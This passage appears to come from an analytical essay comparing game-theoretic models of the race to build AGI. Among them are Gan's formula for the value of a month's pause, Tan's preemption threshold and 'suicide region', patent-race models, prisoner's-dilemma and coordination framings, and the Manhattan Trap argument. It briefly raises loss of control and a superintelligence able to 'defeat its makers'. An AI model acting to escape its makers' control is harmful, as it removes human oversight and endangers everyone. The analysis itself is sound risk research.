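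Counting future generations can reverse the balance between speed and safety. Bostrom notes that his 2003 paper showed very long delays can then be best if they reduce the risk of extinction. If humanity could survive for another 100 million years, waiting 1,000 years would use up one hundred-thousandth of that time. If the delay lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save a hundredth of that time on average, 1,000 times what it used up.

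On this view, the main danger of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligence launched that year would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, and that each year of safety research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers add about 0.0001 percentage points of risk a year. Other technologies pose much larger dangers, such as engineered diseases, which an aligned superintelligence could help prevent. But speed would reduce the total risk only if those dangers added more than about one percentage point a year. McAleese's estimates are rough, but even if they were wrong by a factor of several thousand, natural disasters would not be a reason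 to hurry.

### The value of a month

The analysis so far has assumed that all the danger from AI comes at launch. In practice, companies release a series of increasingly capable systems, and the ones already in use may also be dangerous. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) therefore separates two kinds of hazard, where hazard means the rate at which a catastrophe occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet happened. State hazard comes from using a system of a given capability, and it builds up each month the system is in use. Step hazard comes from creating a more capable system whose behaviour nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capabilities advance, not on how long the advance takes.

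A pause stops the step hazard for as long as it lasts, but the state hazard continues. It helps only if safety researchers use the time to learn things that make later systems less dangerous. Gan's formula for the value of a month's pause is

value = m × A − w.

Here m is the fraction by which a month of safety research reduces all later hazard, A is the total hazard still to come, and w is the hazard from leaving the current system in use for another month.

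Gan applies the formula to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends 18 months later with one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, there is a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control along the way. A total hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so 75% corresponds to a total of 1.386. At the start, a month of research reduces later hazard by about 0.086, and the current system adds only about 0.002. The value of a month is then

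0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117.

A one-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%, and a twelve-month pause would lower it to 40%.

The value of delay falls over the 18 months and turns negative just before the end of the sixteenth. By then the current system is very dangerous, and there is little later danger left for new knowledge to reduce. At the very end, leaving the system in use for a month would carry a risk of about 45%, so stopping research then would prolong exposure when the danger is highest.

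How late a pause is still worthwhile depends on how the company uses its computing power during the pause. A pause is worthwhile until well into the seventeenth month if the company moves that power from capability research to safety research, but stops being worthwhile before the end of the fifteenth if all of it goes to customers. Gan assumes that the newest system stays in use. A company that withdrew it would avoid most of the exposure, but its customers would have to do without it. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the 18 months. If it continued, late pauses would be worth more because more of the hazard would still be ahead.

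The AI Futures Project judged that a strict safety regime would reduce the risk to about 40%, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match, so the figure is not evidence that pauses work. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Within the scenario, though, waiting at the start would reduce the risk even if safety research were 50 times less productive than Gan assumes, because so little danger comes from the early system.

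Gan and Bostrom disagree about when to pause. Bostrom prefers a late pause because researchers learn more from advanced systems. Even when Gan assumed that safety research would become three times as productive over the 18 months, a twelve-month pause at the start was still best. The best time to begin the pause moved to the tenth month only when Gan also assumed that half of the early knowledge would become useless for later systems. Even then, waiting lowered the risk by only about three percentage points more than pausing at once. The main difference is that Bostrom's basic model includes no added danger from AGI that has been built but not fully deployed, whereas Gan's systems are already in use and dangerous. A late pause is therefore much more attractive if developers can keep the new system contained while they study it.

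### When delay is worth more than speed

Delay is worth more when the present danger is large, when waiting reduces it quickly, and when waiting does little harm. Bostrom's formula shows how these conditions trade off for someone who cares only about people now alive. The table gives the slowest rate of safety progress at which any delay raises those people's life expectancy.

| Risk if launched now | Progress needed if success means 1,400 years of life | Progress needed if success adds 20 years |
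|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% a year | 13% a year |
| 10% | 20% a year | 6% a year |
| 25% | 7% a year | 1% a year |
| 50% | 2% a year | none |
| 75% | 1% a year | none |

"None" means that not launching is better even if safety never improves, because the risk is above the 33% threshold.

According to Gan, surveys of AI researchers put the median estimate of the danger at 5% to 10%. Someone who accepts that estimate, expects 1,400 years of life and ignores future generations would want to wait only if safety work removed at least a fifth of the risk each year. Gan assumes that it removes about 64% a year, but this figure rests on a guess. If the true rate is 5%, that person should launch as soon as possible, and a race would need no special explanation.

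Few people hold all of these views. Those who expect AI's benefits to be more ordinary should wait even if progress is much slower, and those who give real weight to future generations should wait at almost any rate of progress, unless other dangers are growing quickly. For them, delay was worth more than speed if the extra time would have gone into making AI safer.

The strongest reason to doubt this conclusion is Bostrom's point that time may be more useful after AGI exists than before. If so, it could be right to hurry now and wait later. But this works only if the leader is still able to wait then. Bostrom observes that the leading developers are only months apart, and that a leader's voluntary pause ends when a competitor catches up.

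## Preemption when the catastrophe would hit both sides

Preemption means acting earlier than one would alone, because a rival may act first. It can eliminate the value of delay even when nobody faces a catastrophe. Suppose two oil companies can drill in the same field, and the first to drill gets all the oil. If either waits for a higher price, the other may drill first, so one of them drills as soon as the oil is worth slightly more than the cost of the well. Tan argues that when a catastrophe would hit both rivals, they act even earlier, deploying AGI when they expect to lose by it.

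### Tan's model

Two states compete to deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five numbers:

- V is the value of a safe AGI.
- S is the follower's share of that value.
- π is the probability that the AGI is safe.
- D is the damage that each state suffers if the AGI is unsafe.
- I is the leader's cost of deploying it.

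The leader's expected payoff is

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower's is

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The follower saves the cost of deployment but suffers the same expected damage, (1 − π)D. A state is indifferent between leading and following when the two payoffs are equal. The damage then appears on both sides of the equation and cancels, which leaves

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Tan calls this value the preemption threshold. Above it, each state would rather lead than follow, however large D is.

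A state with no rival would compare deploying with doing nothing. Deploying is worth more than nothing when V is above

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π),

which Tan calls the survival threshold. The table gives both thresholds for S = 0, I = 1 and π = 0.8. It also gives the threshold for a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who adds up the two states' payoffs and so counts the damage twice.

| Deploy when V is above | Damage of 50 | Damage of 100 |
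|---|---|---|
| Preemption threshold | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Survival threshold | 13.75 | 26.25 |
| Social planner's threshold | 26.25 | 51.25 |

Tan calls the band between the preemption and survival thresholds the "suicide region". If the damage is 50 and AGI is worth anything between 1.25 and 13.75, the states race to deploy it at an expected loss. Doubling the damage doubles the width of the band.

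If the damage were zero, the survival threshold would also be 1.25, and the states would behave like the two oil companies. So in this model, the danger raises the value at which deployment becomes worthwhile, but states still deploy at the same value, no sooner than they would without the danger.

Tan's algebra contains two slips, neither of which affects the main result. The width of the band should be the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, but Tan subtracts them the other way round and gets a negative width. The band exists when

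D > SI / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π)),

whereas Tan's condition includes V, which neither threshold depends on. If the follower gets nothing, any damage at all creates a band. If it gets a quarter of the prize, the damage must be greater than 2.5.

Taken literally, the model implies that rivalry can drastically shorten the time a state waits before deploying AGI. Tan assumes that the AGI's chance of being safe, π, rises with the time τ before deployment, so that π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. Suppose that V is 10, D is 50 and λ is 0.2 a year. A state with no rival would wait at least nine and a half years, until the AGI had an 85% chance of being safe. After about six months, when that chance was only 10%, a state that expected its rival to deploy at any moment would rather deploy first than let its rival do so.

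### The contrast with nuclear weapons

Tan contrasts this race with nuclear deterrence, in which a larger disaster does make states more careful. Suppose a state is considering a nuclear first strike, where π is now the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can retaliate. Holding back keeps the peace and gives the state roughly 0, so it should strike only if the gain is above (I + (1 − π)D) / π, which rises with D. This threshold is 13.75 with the numbers used above, and 460 if the strike has only a 10% chance of success.

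In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan concludes that mutually assured destruction is "merely a baseline condition" and no longer deters anyone in the AGI race, where the danger is global but only the winner gets the prize.

However, the two calculations make different assumptions about the rival. Tan assumes that a state that holds back from a nuclear strike will not suffer one, but that a state that holds back from AGI will see its rival deploy it. If a state were certain of an imminent nuclear attack, it would also have little to gain from holding back. If it were certain that its rival would not deploy AGI, it would compare deployment with 0, which gives the same threshold of 13.75 as in the nuclear case.

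The nuclear case still differs, because nuclear powers can deter an enemy by threatening retaliation. Tan sees no equivalent for AGI, since the winner would dominate the loser completely. But a state might threaten its rival before the AGI is ready. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, summarizes an argument by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers would stop a rival's bid for superintelligence with cyberattacks on its data centres, or even physical strikes. If states expected such attacks, trying to lead would be worth less than Tan assumes.

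### The saviour premium

So far, both states' systems have been equally safe. If a state believes that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, it has a further reason to go first. With S = 0, the advantage of leading over following becomes

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It measures the damage the state expects to prevent by deploying its own system before its rival can deploy a more dangerous one.

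Even a small difference in perceived safety can matter more than the prize. If the damage D is 50 and a state thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's 78%, the premium is 1, which covers the cost of deployment. The state would then rather lead than follow if AGI had any economic value at all. Because the damage no longer cancels, a larger D makes leading more attractive, so the people most worried about catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan reads public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of this reasoning.

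Both states can believe they are the safer one, though at most one can be right. The premium can also be negative. If a state thought its rival's AGI had a 90% chance of being safe and its own had an 80% chance, it would want to lead only if V was above 7.5.

### What changes if both can wait

Tan compares leading with following and leaves out the case in which neither state deploys. Suppose V is 10 and D is 50, which is inside the suicide region. Leading is worth

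0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 − 1 = −3,

and following is worth −10. A state that has to do one or the other should lead. But if both states wait, each gets 0, which is better than either.

Racing therefore makes sense only for a state that thinks its rival is likely enough to deploy anyway. If the rival deploys with probability p, waiting is worth −10p on average, which is better than the −3 from racing as long as p is below 30%. If the state thinks the rival's system has only a 70% chance of being safe, following is worth −15, and waiting is better only while p is below 20%. The saviour premium makes the state more willing to race, but the decision still depends on how likely the rival is to deploy.

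The choice changes when waiting also makes the system safer. In the previous section's example, an unsafe system costs 400, launching now is worth 0, and waiting a year for more safety work is worth 47.5. Now suppose there is a rival with an equally risky system, who launches first with probability p and takes the whole prize. The rival's system has a 20% chance of being unsafe, so its launch costs the state that waited 0.2 × 400 = 80 on average, and waiting is worth

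(1 − p) × 47.5 − p × 80.

This is above 0 as long as p is below about 37%.

If the loss is 1,000, launching now is worth −120. Launching after a year of safety work would still have a negative value, so a side that waits does best by never launching. Waiting is then worth −200 if the rival launches and 0 otherwise, so it is better than launching now as long as p is below 60%. The table gives the result for other losses.

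| Loss if the system is unsafe | Value of launching now | Waiting is better if the rival's chance of launching first is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 17% |
| 400 | 0 | 37% |
| 1,000 | −120 | 60% |
| 4,000 | −720 | 90% |
| 10,000 | −1,920 | 96% |

A larger disaster therefore favours waiting, unless the rival is certain to act. If p is 100%, the loss cancels out, as in Tan's argument, and launching first is better by 80 however large the loss is. At any lower probability, a large enough loss makes waiting the better choice. However, a state that never launches remains exposed to its rival permanently, so in the last three rows p has to cover all later years as well as the next one.

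Tan in effect sets p at 100% by treating the race as already under way. This is defensible if both states expect the value of AGI, V, to keep rising. Once V passes 13.75, leading is worth more than 0, so a state would deploy even if its rival were willing to wait. Each state can therefore expect the other to deploy at about that point. When V reaches 13, leading is worth −0.6, but a state that waits would soon come second, which is worth −10, so it is better to go first. The same reasoning applies when V is 12 or 11, and so on down to 1.25.

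This argument is valid, but it depends on each state being sure that the other will follow the whole chain of reasoning and act on it. It also depends on both states expecting that AGI will one day be valuable enough to justify the danger even without a rival. If either condition fails, the states inside the band are in a coordination game, because each prefers to wait if the other waits.

Tan's thresholds also compare payoffs at a single moment. The paper includes an equation for how the value of AGI fluctuates over time, but the thresholds don't use it. So although the paper begins with a puzzle about the value of delay, Tan leaves calculating that value to future research. Tan shows that a state gains nothing by waiting if its rival is about to deploy, which is narrower than the claim that delay has no value in a race.

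### Patent races in which both firms wait

The patent-race result that Tan cites shows more precisely when rivalry destroys the value of delay. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) models two firms that can each pay a fixed cost to start a research project. The value of the patent rises and falls unpredictably, and only one firm can win it. A firm that has started has the same chance of making the discovery each year, so the second firm to start can still win.

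The first firm to start has an advantage, but its rival might then lose the patent at any time, so the rival has less reason to wait and starts sooner. Each firm may therefore hold back for fear of setting off a race. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one breaks away near the end and the sprint begins.

One firm will preempt the other if leading would at any point be worth more than waiting together. Otherwise, both firms can wait and then start at the same moment, later than a firm with no rival would. They could still race if each fears that the other is about to start, but Weeds calls such preemption "somewhat irrational" because both would do better by waiting together.

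The table applies the formulas to an invented case with an interest rate of 5%, a 5% chance of discovery per year for each active firm, and no trend in the patent's value. It shows how many times the project's cost the patent must be worth before a firm starts.

| | Patent value fluctuates by 30% a year | Patent value fluctuates by 60% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Firm with no rival | 5.0 | 10.8 |
| First firm in a race | 2.9 | 5.1 |
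| Second firm in a race | 5.8 | 10.5 |
| Both firms, if they wait together | not an equilibrium | 16.2 |

With moderate uncertainty, the first firm starts when the patent is worth just over half of what a firm with no rival would wait for. With high uncertainty, the firms can both wait until the patent is worth 16 times the cost.

Firms are also more likely to wait together when discovery takes longer or interest rates are higher. If discovery is almost immediate, the value of delay disappears and the first firm starts as soon as it can break even. Tan's race resembles this case because the first state to deploy wins at once. The speed of victory therefore matters as much as the shared catastrophe. If the first state to deploy AGI needed several years to turn it into a decisive advantage, its rival would have time to respond, and fear of that response might restrain both.

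Weeds's patent model is closer than Tan's to what the two countries visibly did, because its firms decide when to start research, while Tan's states decide when to deploy. But the fear of setting off a race restrains only firms that have not yet started, and companies in both countries were already building advanced AI when the acceleration began. Those companies could also slow down or stop, which the firms in Weeds's model cannot do.

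*Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2015) extends the earlier theory to a wider range of irreversible investments by two firms. It shows that the firms can avoid preempting each other under some conditions, but that at certain times they cannot delay. The existence of a rival is therefore not enough to show that waiting was impossible.

### Models in which greater danger slows the race

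Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found, as Tan did, that rivals can race at an expected loss. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, they analyzed companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Other models contradict Tan's stronger claim that the size of the disaster makes no difference. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep improving their technology until they decide to stop for good. Each company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Only further progress by the leading company can cause a disaster, which would end both companies' profits.

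If each company immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the extra profit from continuing alone no longer justifies the danger. For example, a company is past that point if another month of progress would permanently raise its profits by 2% but carry a 3% chance of disaster. It can stop safely because its rival will see this and also prefer to stop. When the danger is greater, the companies reach that point sooner and so race less.

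Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that news of a stop arrives late and that a company is unsure whether its rival is the kind that never stops. This generalizes the test with probability p. If trust is low, both companies race until disaster. If it is intermediate, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what each expects. If it is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

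*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result when companies can slow down and speed up again. In its model, the hazard depends on how far the most advanced system is ahead of safety research. Among the simple equilibria the paper compares, only racing is possible when the hazard is low, both racing and pacing are possible at intermediate levels, and only pacing is possible when the hazard is high. Companies can choose pacing even though they care only about their own profits. Unlike in Tan's model, when the leader slows down, everyone, including the leader, becomes safer immediately.

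A large enough disaster can even justify pausing when the rival is certain to race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that a state which pauses to work on safety may still reach superintelligence first. They also assume that the winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced and no chance if it paused. If two evenly matched states compete for a winner-take-all prize and uncertainty about the technology is low, a state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of winning. According to the paper's formula, pausing is then better if a catastrophe would be at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Doubling the uncertainty lowers that threshold to about 2.2.

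The damage doesn't cancel here because a state that pauses makes a catastrophe less likely, whereas Tan's follower has no influence on the danger. An 18% chance of winning seems high for a state that has paused, and without it the argument for pausing alone would fail. But a state can reduce the danger without winning, perhaps by sharing its safety research, and any such reduction would keep the damage in the calculation.

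Whether the rival will deploy anyway, as Tan assumes, also depends on how hostile the states are and how capable the rival is. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, analyzes a race in which states can wait until they know how to use a technology more safely. In this race, a highly hostile state that is close behind will cut corners on safety to get ahead. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if the state that is behind is not very capable, that state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up.

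### Tan's remedies

Because the damage cancels, Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail and proposes to change the payoffs. One remedy is a liability that only the leader has to pay. If the leader pays a penalty P when its AGI turns out to be unsafe, the preemption threshold rises to

(I + (1 − π)P) / ((1 − 2S)π).

If the damage to each state is 50, a penalty of 100 raises the threshold from 1.25 to 26.25, which is the social planner's threshold. In general, the right penalty is twice the damage to each state, because the planner counts the damage to both.

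Nobody could collect the penalty after a global catastrophe, so Tan wants the leader to deposit the money in advance and forfeit it by deploying AGI without an independent safety certificate. Tan concedes that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of such a catastrophe, but argues that a smaller deposit would still help and that the full rule could work for disasters the world would survive.

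The deposit could be smaller than the penalty in the formula. That penalty applies only if the AGI is unsafe, which has a 20% chance in the example, whereas an uncertified leader would always lose the deposit. A deposit of 20 would therefore deter as much as a penalty of 100.

The liability also doesn't eliminate the suicide region in Tan's original sense. At the new threshold of 26.25, the leader still expects to lose 10 and deploys only because following would be just as bad. The penalty also raises the survival threshold, to 38.75, so the region moves up but stays the same width. The penalty does postpone deployment until AGI is worth the danger to the two states together. A harder problem is who would enforce the rule, since Tan's players are sovereign states.

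Tan's other remedy is to share the prize, so that coming second is less frightening. States could agree in advance to a windfall clause, under which the winner would share the gains from AGI. The follower's share must be at least

(1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

to raise the preemption threshold to the social planner's. In the example this is about 48%, and it approaches half as the damage grows. Smaller shares achieve little. Giving the follower a tenth of the prize raises the threshold only from 1.25 to 1.56, and giving it a quarter raises it to 2.5. Such a promise would also be hard to believe under Tan's own assumptions, because a winner with total dominance could break it without consequences.

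Tan also argues that a state could safely wait until V reached the survival threshold if monitoring let it verify that its rival would be unable to deploy AGI for a long time. Tan thus accepts that the race depends on what each state expects the other to do. But monitoring could backfire near the end of the race, because a state that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing.

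### Whether a smaller disaster would slow the race

Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster, such as a financial crash caused by trading systems or a power failure that cuts off hospitals, will not slow the race by itself. Many people expect such a "warning shot" to shock governments into cooperating, much as a nuclear accident might. The disaster might convince both states that D is larger than they thought, but D cancels out. If each state also believes that its own AGI is safer, a larger D increases the saviour premium and speeds up the race. In Tan's view, a warning shot would help only if it led governments to introduce liability or prize-sharing.

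This prediction depends on the same assumption about the rival. Suppose a state thinks its rival has a 50% chance of launching first. In the earlier example, it should launch now if it expects the harm from an unsafe system to be 400, but wait if a warning shot convinces it that the harm would be 1,000. A disaster that visibly alarmed both governments might also make each think the other less likely to launch.

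A warning shot could slow the race even in Tan's model if it showed that AI was less likely to be safe. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the preemption threshold would double from 1.25 to 2.5, so the states would wait longer. But the survival threshold would rise much further, from 13.75 to 77.5, which would widen the suicide region.

The prediction concerns what states do, so statements of alarm cannot refute it. Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei called for pacing in September 2026 and that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support, but a better test is whether anyone slows down.

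## Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game

The first formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Teams compete to build a powerful AI and can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. Suppose there are two teams, each thinks its rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, and dropping all precautions makes up for even the largest possible gap in skill. If neither team knows its own skill or its rival's, each cuts its precautions until the chance of disaster is 50%. Both would do better if both took full precautions, but each could then gain by cutting its own. With five teams, the risk rises to 80%. With two teams that know their own and each other's skill, it is 67%, because a leader takes more risks when its rival is close behind.

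### Speed against danger

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams always end up in a prisoner's dilemma if the contest is fierce enough. Abraham and colleagues found a threshold beyond which two countries are in a coordination game instead. In their model, one of the two countries is certain to develop AGI first. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. Each country chooses a baseline speed or an accelerated one. At equal speeds, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, the extra danger lowers both countries' payoffs by c, no matter who comes first.

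The table gives the results for A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, with the country's own payoff before its rival's.

| Country's speed | Rival's speed | Payoffs if c = 10 | Payoffs if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 34, 66 | 14, 46 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 66, 34 | 46, 14 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50, 50 | 30, 30 |

When c is 10, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 30, a country does best by matching its rival, so the race is a coordination game.

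Accelerating always raises a country's chance of coming first by 20 percentage points. Coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, so the extra speed is worth 16. If the rival stays at the baseline, the country that accelerates also brings the danger on itself and pays c. If the rival is already accelerating, both countries pay c anyway, and it cancels out as the damage does in Tan's model. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

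(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game if c is larger. A cost of 16 need not mean that catastrophe is likely. If a catastrophe would cost each country 800, or eight times the value of coming first, c reaches 16 when acceleration adds two percentage points to the risk.

In the coordination game, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 16/c. This threshold is 53% when c is 30 and 16% when c is 100, so a country needs less trust in its rival when the danger is greater.

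The model assumes that one reckless country creates the whole danger, even if the careful one wins. If only the winner's AGI mattered, a careful country could make everyone safer by winning. With the same numbers, the game would then be a prisoner's dilemma below a cost of about 23 and a coordination game between about 23 and 53. Above about 53, holding back would be better even against a rival that accelerates.

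### What repeated choices add

Countries can change their speed as they go, and they earn money from AI long before AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues therefore also let the countries play many rounds. In each round, there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive, and the countries then collect an interim return from the AI they have. If each country picks one speed and keeps it, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

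((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

C is a country's interim return when both hold back, and F is its return when it alone accelerates.

Suppose p is 90%. When c is 10, restraint requires the per-round payoff from holding back (C) to exceed the payoff from accelerating alone (F) by at least 0.67. When c is 30, restraint is possible only if F exceeds C by no more than 1.56. F is probably larger than C, because a country whose companies release better products sooner will probably earn more. Enough extra revenue can turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, even if nobody's view of AGI changes.

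Repetition also lets countries punish each other for accelerating. Each can hold back as long as the other does, and accelerate permanently once the other accelerates. The country that accelerates first then has a head start only until its rival responds. If interim returns are the same at every speed, the threat of punishment lowers the dividing line from 16 to 16 × (1 − p), or 1.6 when p is 90%. Restraint can then hold when c is 10, even though a single choice with the same payoffs would be a prisoner's dilemma.

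In this version, a round is the time a country needs to notice that its rival has accelerated and to respond, so 1 − p is the chance that AGI arrives before the country can respond. If that chance is 70%, the dividing line is 11.2 and restraint fails when c is 10. Punishment therefore works best when AGI is distant and cheating is easy to see. It also fails if both countries know which round is the last, because each would accelerate in that round, which removes the reason for restraint in the round before, and so on back to the first.

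Punishment cannot help if both countries prefer a mutual race. When p is 90%, they can expect nine rounds of interim returns before AGI. If each earned 1.2 more per round when both accelerated than when both held back, each would gain 10.8 in all. That would outweigh a loss of 10, so the game would be a deadlock. This possibility deserves more attention than it gets, given how fast AI companies' revenue has grown.

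Another weakness of Abraham and colleagues' model is that countries cannot gain time by holding back. The model keeps p the same at both speeds, so acceleration changes who develops AGI first but not when. All the benefit of restraint therefore has to come from c.

### How likely catastrophe must be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* expresses the dividing line as a probability. If neither state builds superintelligence, nothing changes and each gets 0. If one state builds it alone, there is a probability q that it destroys everyone, which costs D. Otherwise the builder gains W. Building alone is worth

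(1 − q)W − qD,

which is below 0 when

q > W / (W + D).

Above this threshold, a state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

The table shows the payoffs on each side of the threshold for W = 10 and D = 90. Losing to a rival's safe system lowers a state's payoff by 10, and in a mutual race each state is equally likely to win.

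| | 5% chance of doom | 20% chance of doom |
|---|---|---|
| Building alone | 5 | −10 |
| Mutual pause | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual race | −4.5 | −18 |
| Pausing alone | −14 | −26 |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of doom is 5%, and a coordination game if it is 20%. The post is partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that states cannot stop racing unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. Ash's claim is correct only for someone who thinks doom is about as bad as winning is good.

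The formula doesn't include the harm from losing, so the post is right that a greater fear of losing cannot turn a coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma. But the more a state fears losing, the more it must trust its rival before it should pause. At a 20% chance of doom, a state with the payoffs in the table should pause unless it thinks its rival is more than 56% likely to build. If the harm from losing were 50 instead of 10, that limit would drop to 29%.

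If losing the race carried a penalty of only 2, perhaps because the rival would share many of the benefits, there would also be a deadlock at low risks. Both states would prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause if they put the chance of doom below about 4%. If their estimate rose, they would face a prisoner's dilemma between 4% and 10%, and a coordination game above 10%.

A reader of the post objected that the benefit of winning might be as large as the harm of doom. Superintelligence could enormously extend the life of a leader who would otherwise die of old age, and the same benefit justified large risks in Bostrom's analysis. The post's author replied that heads of government don't consider life extension when they decide about AI, though heads of companies might.

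The payoff of 0 for a mutual pause also leaves out the value of delay. If a pause lets the states build a safer system later, it has some value v greater than 0. The threshold is then (W − v) / (W + D), which is 6% if v is 4. The more valuable delay is, the less danger it takes to make restraint an equilibrium. But a state that paused alone would not get v, because its rival would build in the meantime.

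### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

The payoffs in these models are assumptions. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual case for racing itself implies the payoffs of a coordination game. That case assumes that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. It also assumes that states act rationally, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean. Without these premises, a state would not need to race to survive.

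If both premises are true, a race could start a war. A state that is about to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack before its rival finishes the project, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. The leader would be safe from attack if the rival did not understand the stakes, but then the rival would not be racing and the leader would have no reason to race. The leader would also be safe if it could hide the project, but the huge data centres and heavy electricity use would be hard to conceal. The rival might not attack if it expected to win, but it would then have to be close behind, which would leave the leader no time to spare for safety. Protecting the research from spies would make it harder for the rival to keep up, but would also give the rival more reason to attack.

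If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, losing control of it would also be more harmful and more likely. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat its makers. The advantage would probably require a sudden leap, since rivals could match or disrupt gradual progress. After a sudden leap, researchers would have little time to adapt their methods of control, and a race would take resources away from that work.

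Even if a state won the race and kept control of its system, the few people who commanded the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country as over its enemies. This would make a coup much easier, so an American project meant to save liberal democracy from authoritarian rule could end liberal democracy instead.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer that neither built superintelligence, and that each would build it only if it expected the other to. The risks of war and loss of control support this conclusion better than the risk of concentrated power does, because they make it less attractive to race alone. The appeal of racing alone is what separates a prisoner's dilemma from a coordination game. Concentrated power mainly harms citizens. An undemocratic government would have no democracy to lose, and leaders who expected to hold that power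 might see it as a benefit.

It is unclear how much the danger of war adds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop a project, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. An attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence would not fit Katzke and Futerman's premises, but they would also have no reason to race for it.

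Even if the argument is correct, restraint may require a lot of trust. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers Chinese military dominance as bad as human extinction, so it builds. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China building one below 10%.

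But elsewhere in the paper they say that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. The payoffs they use to illustrate a coordination game fit this more hopeful view. A mutual pause is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and pausing alone 0. (The paper's table prints two of these payoffs in reverse order, which would make pausing dominant.) With these payoffs, a state should pause if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will. This threshold is low because a state that pauses alone ends up only slightly worse off than in a mutual race. In the example with the United States and China, by contrast, a state that wrongly trusts its rival loses everything.

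Katzke and Futerman expect a ban on superintelligence to be easier to verify than most arms control. Inspectors usually have to choose between seeing too little to detect cheating and seeing so much that they learn military secrets. A superintelligence project would need some of the largest data centres in the world, which foreign governments can observe from outside. This advantage would disappear if developers could use many smaller sites or ordinary hardware, which Rendall and colleagues expect to be possible in the long run.

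### How the gap between rivals changes the game

Abraham and colleagues model the two countries as equally capable, whereas Roussel and colleagues allow for a capability gap between a leader and a laggard. In their model, a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that paused has none. One state wins even if both pause.

The model has four "worlds", which differ in the outcomes that are stable:

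- In preemption, both states race.
- In trust, both race or both pause, as in a coordination game.
- In subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.
- In safe harmony, both pause.

The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows how bad a catastrophe must be to put the states in each world. A safe victory counts as 1 and a safe defeat as 0, so "2" means that a catastrophe is twice as far below defeat as victory is above it. The figures are for a race in which the winner takes the whole prize and uncertainty about the technology is low.

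| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no gap) | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
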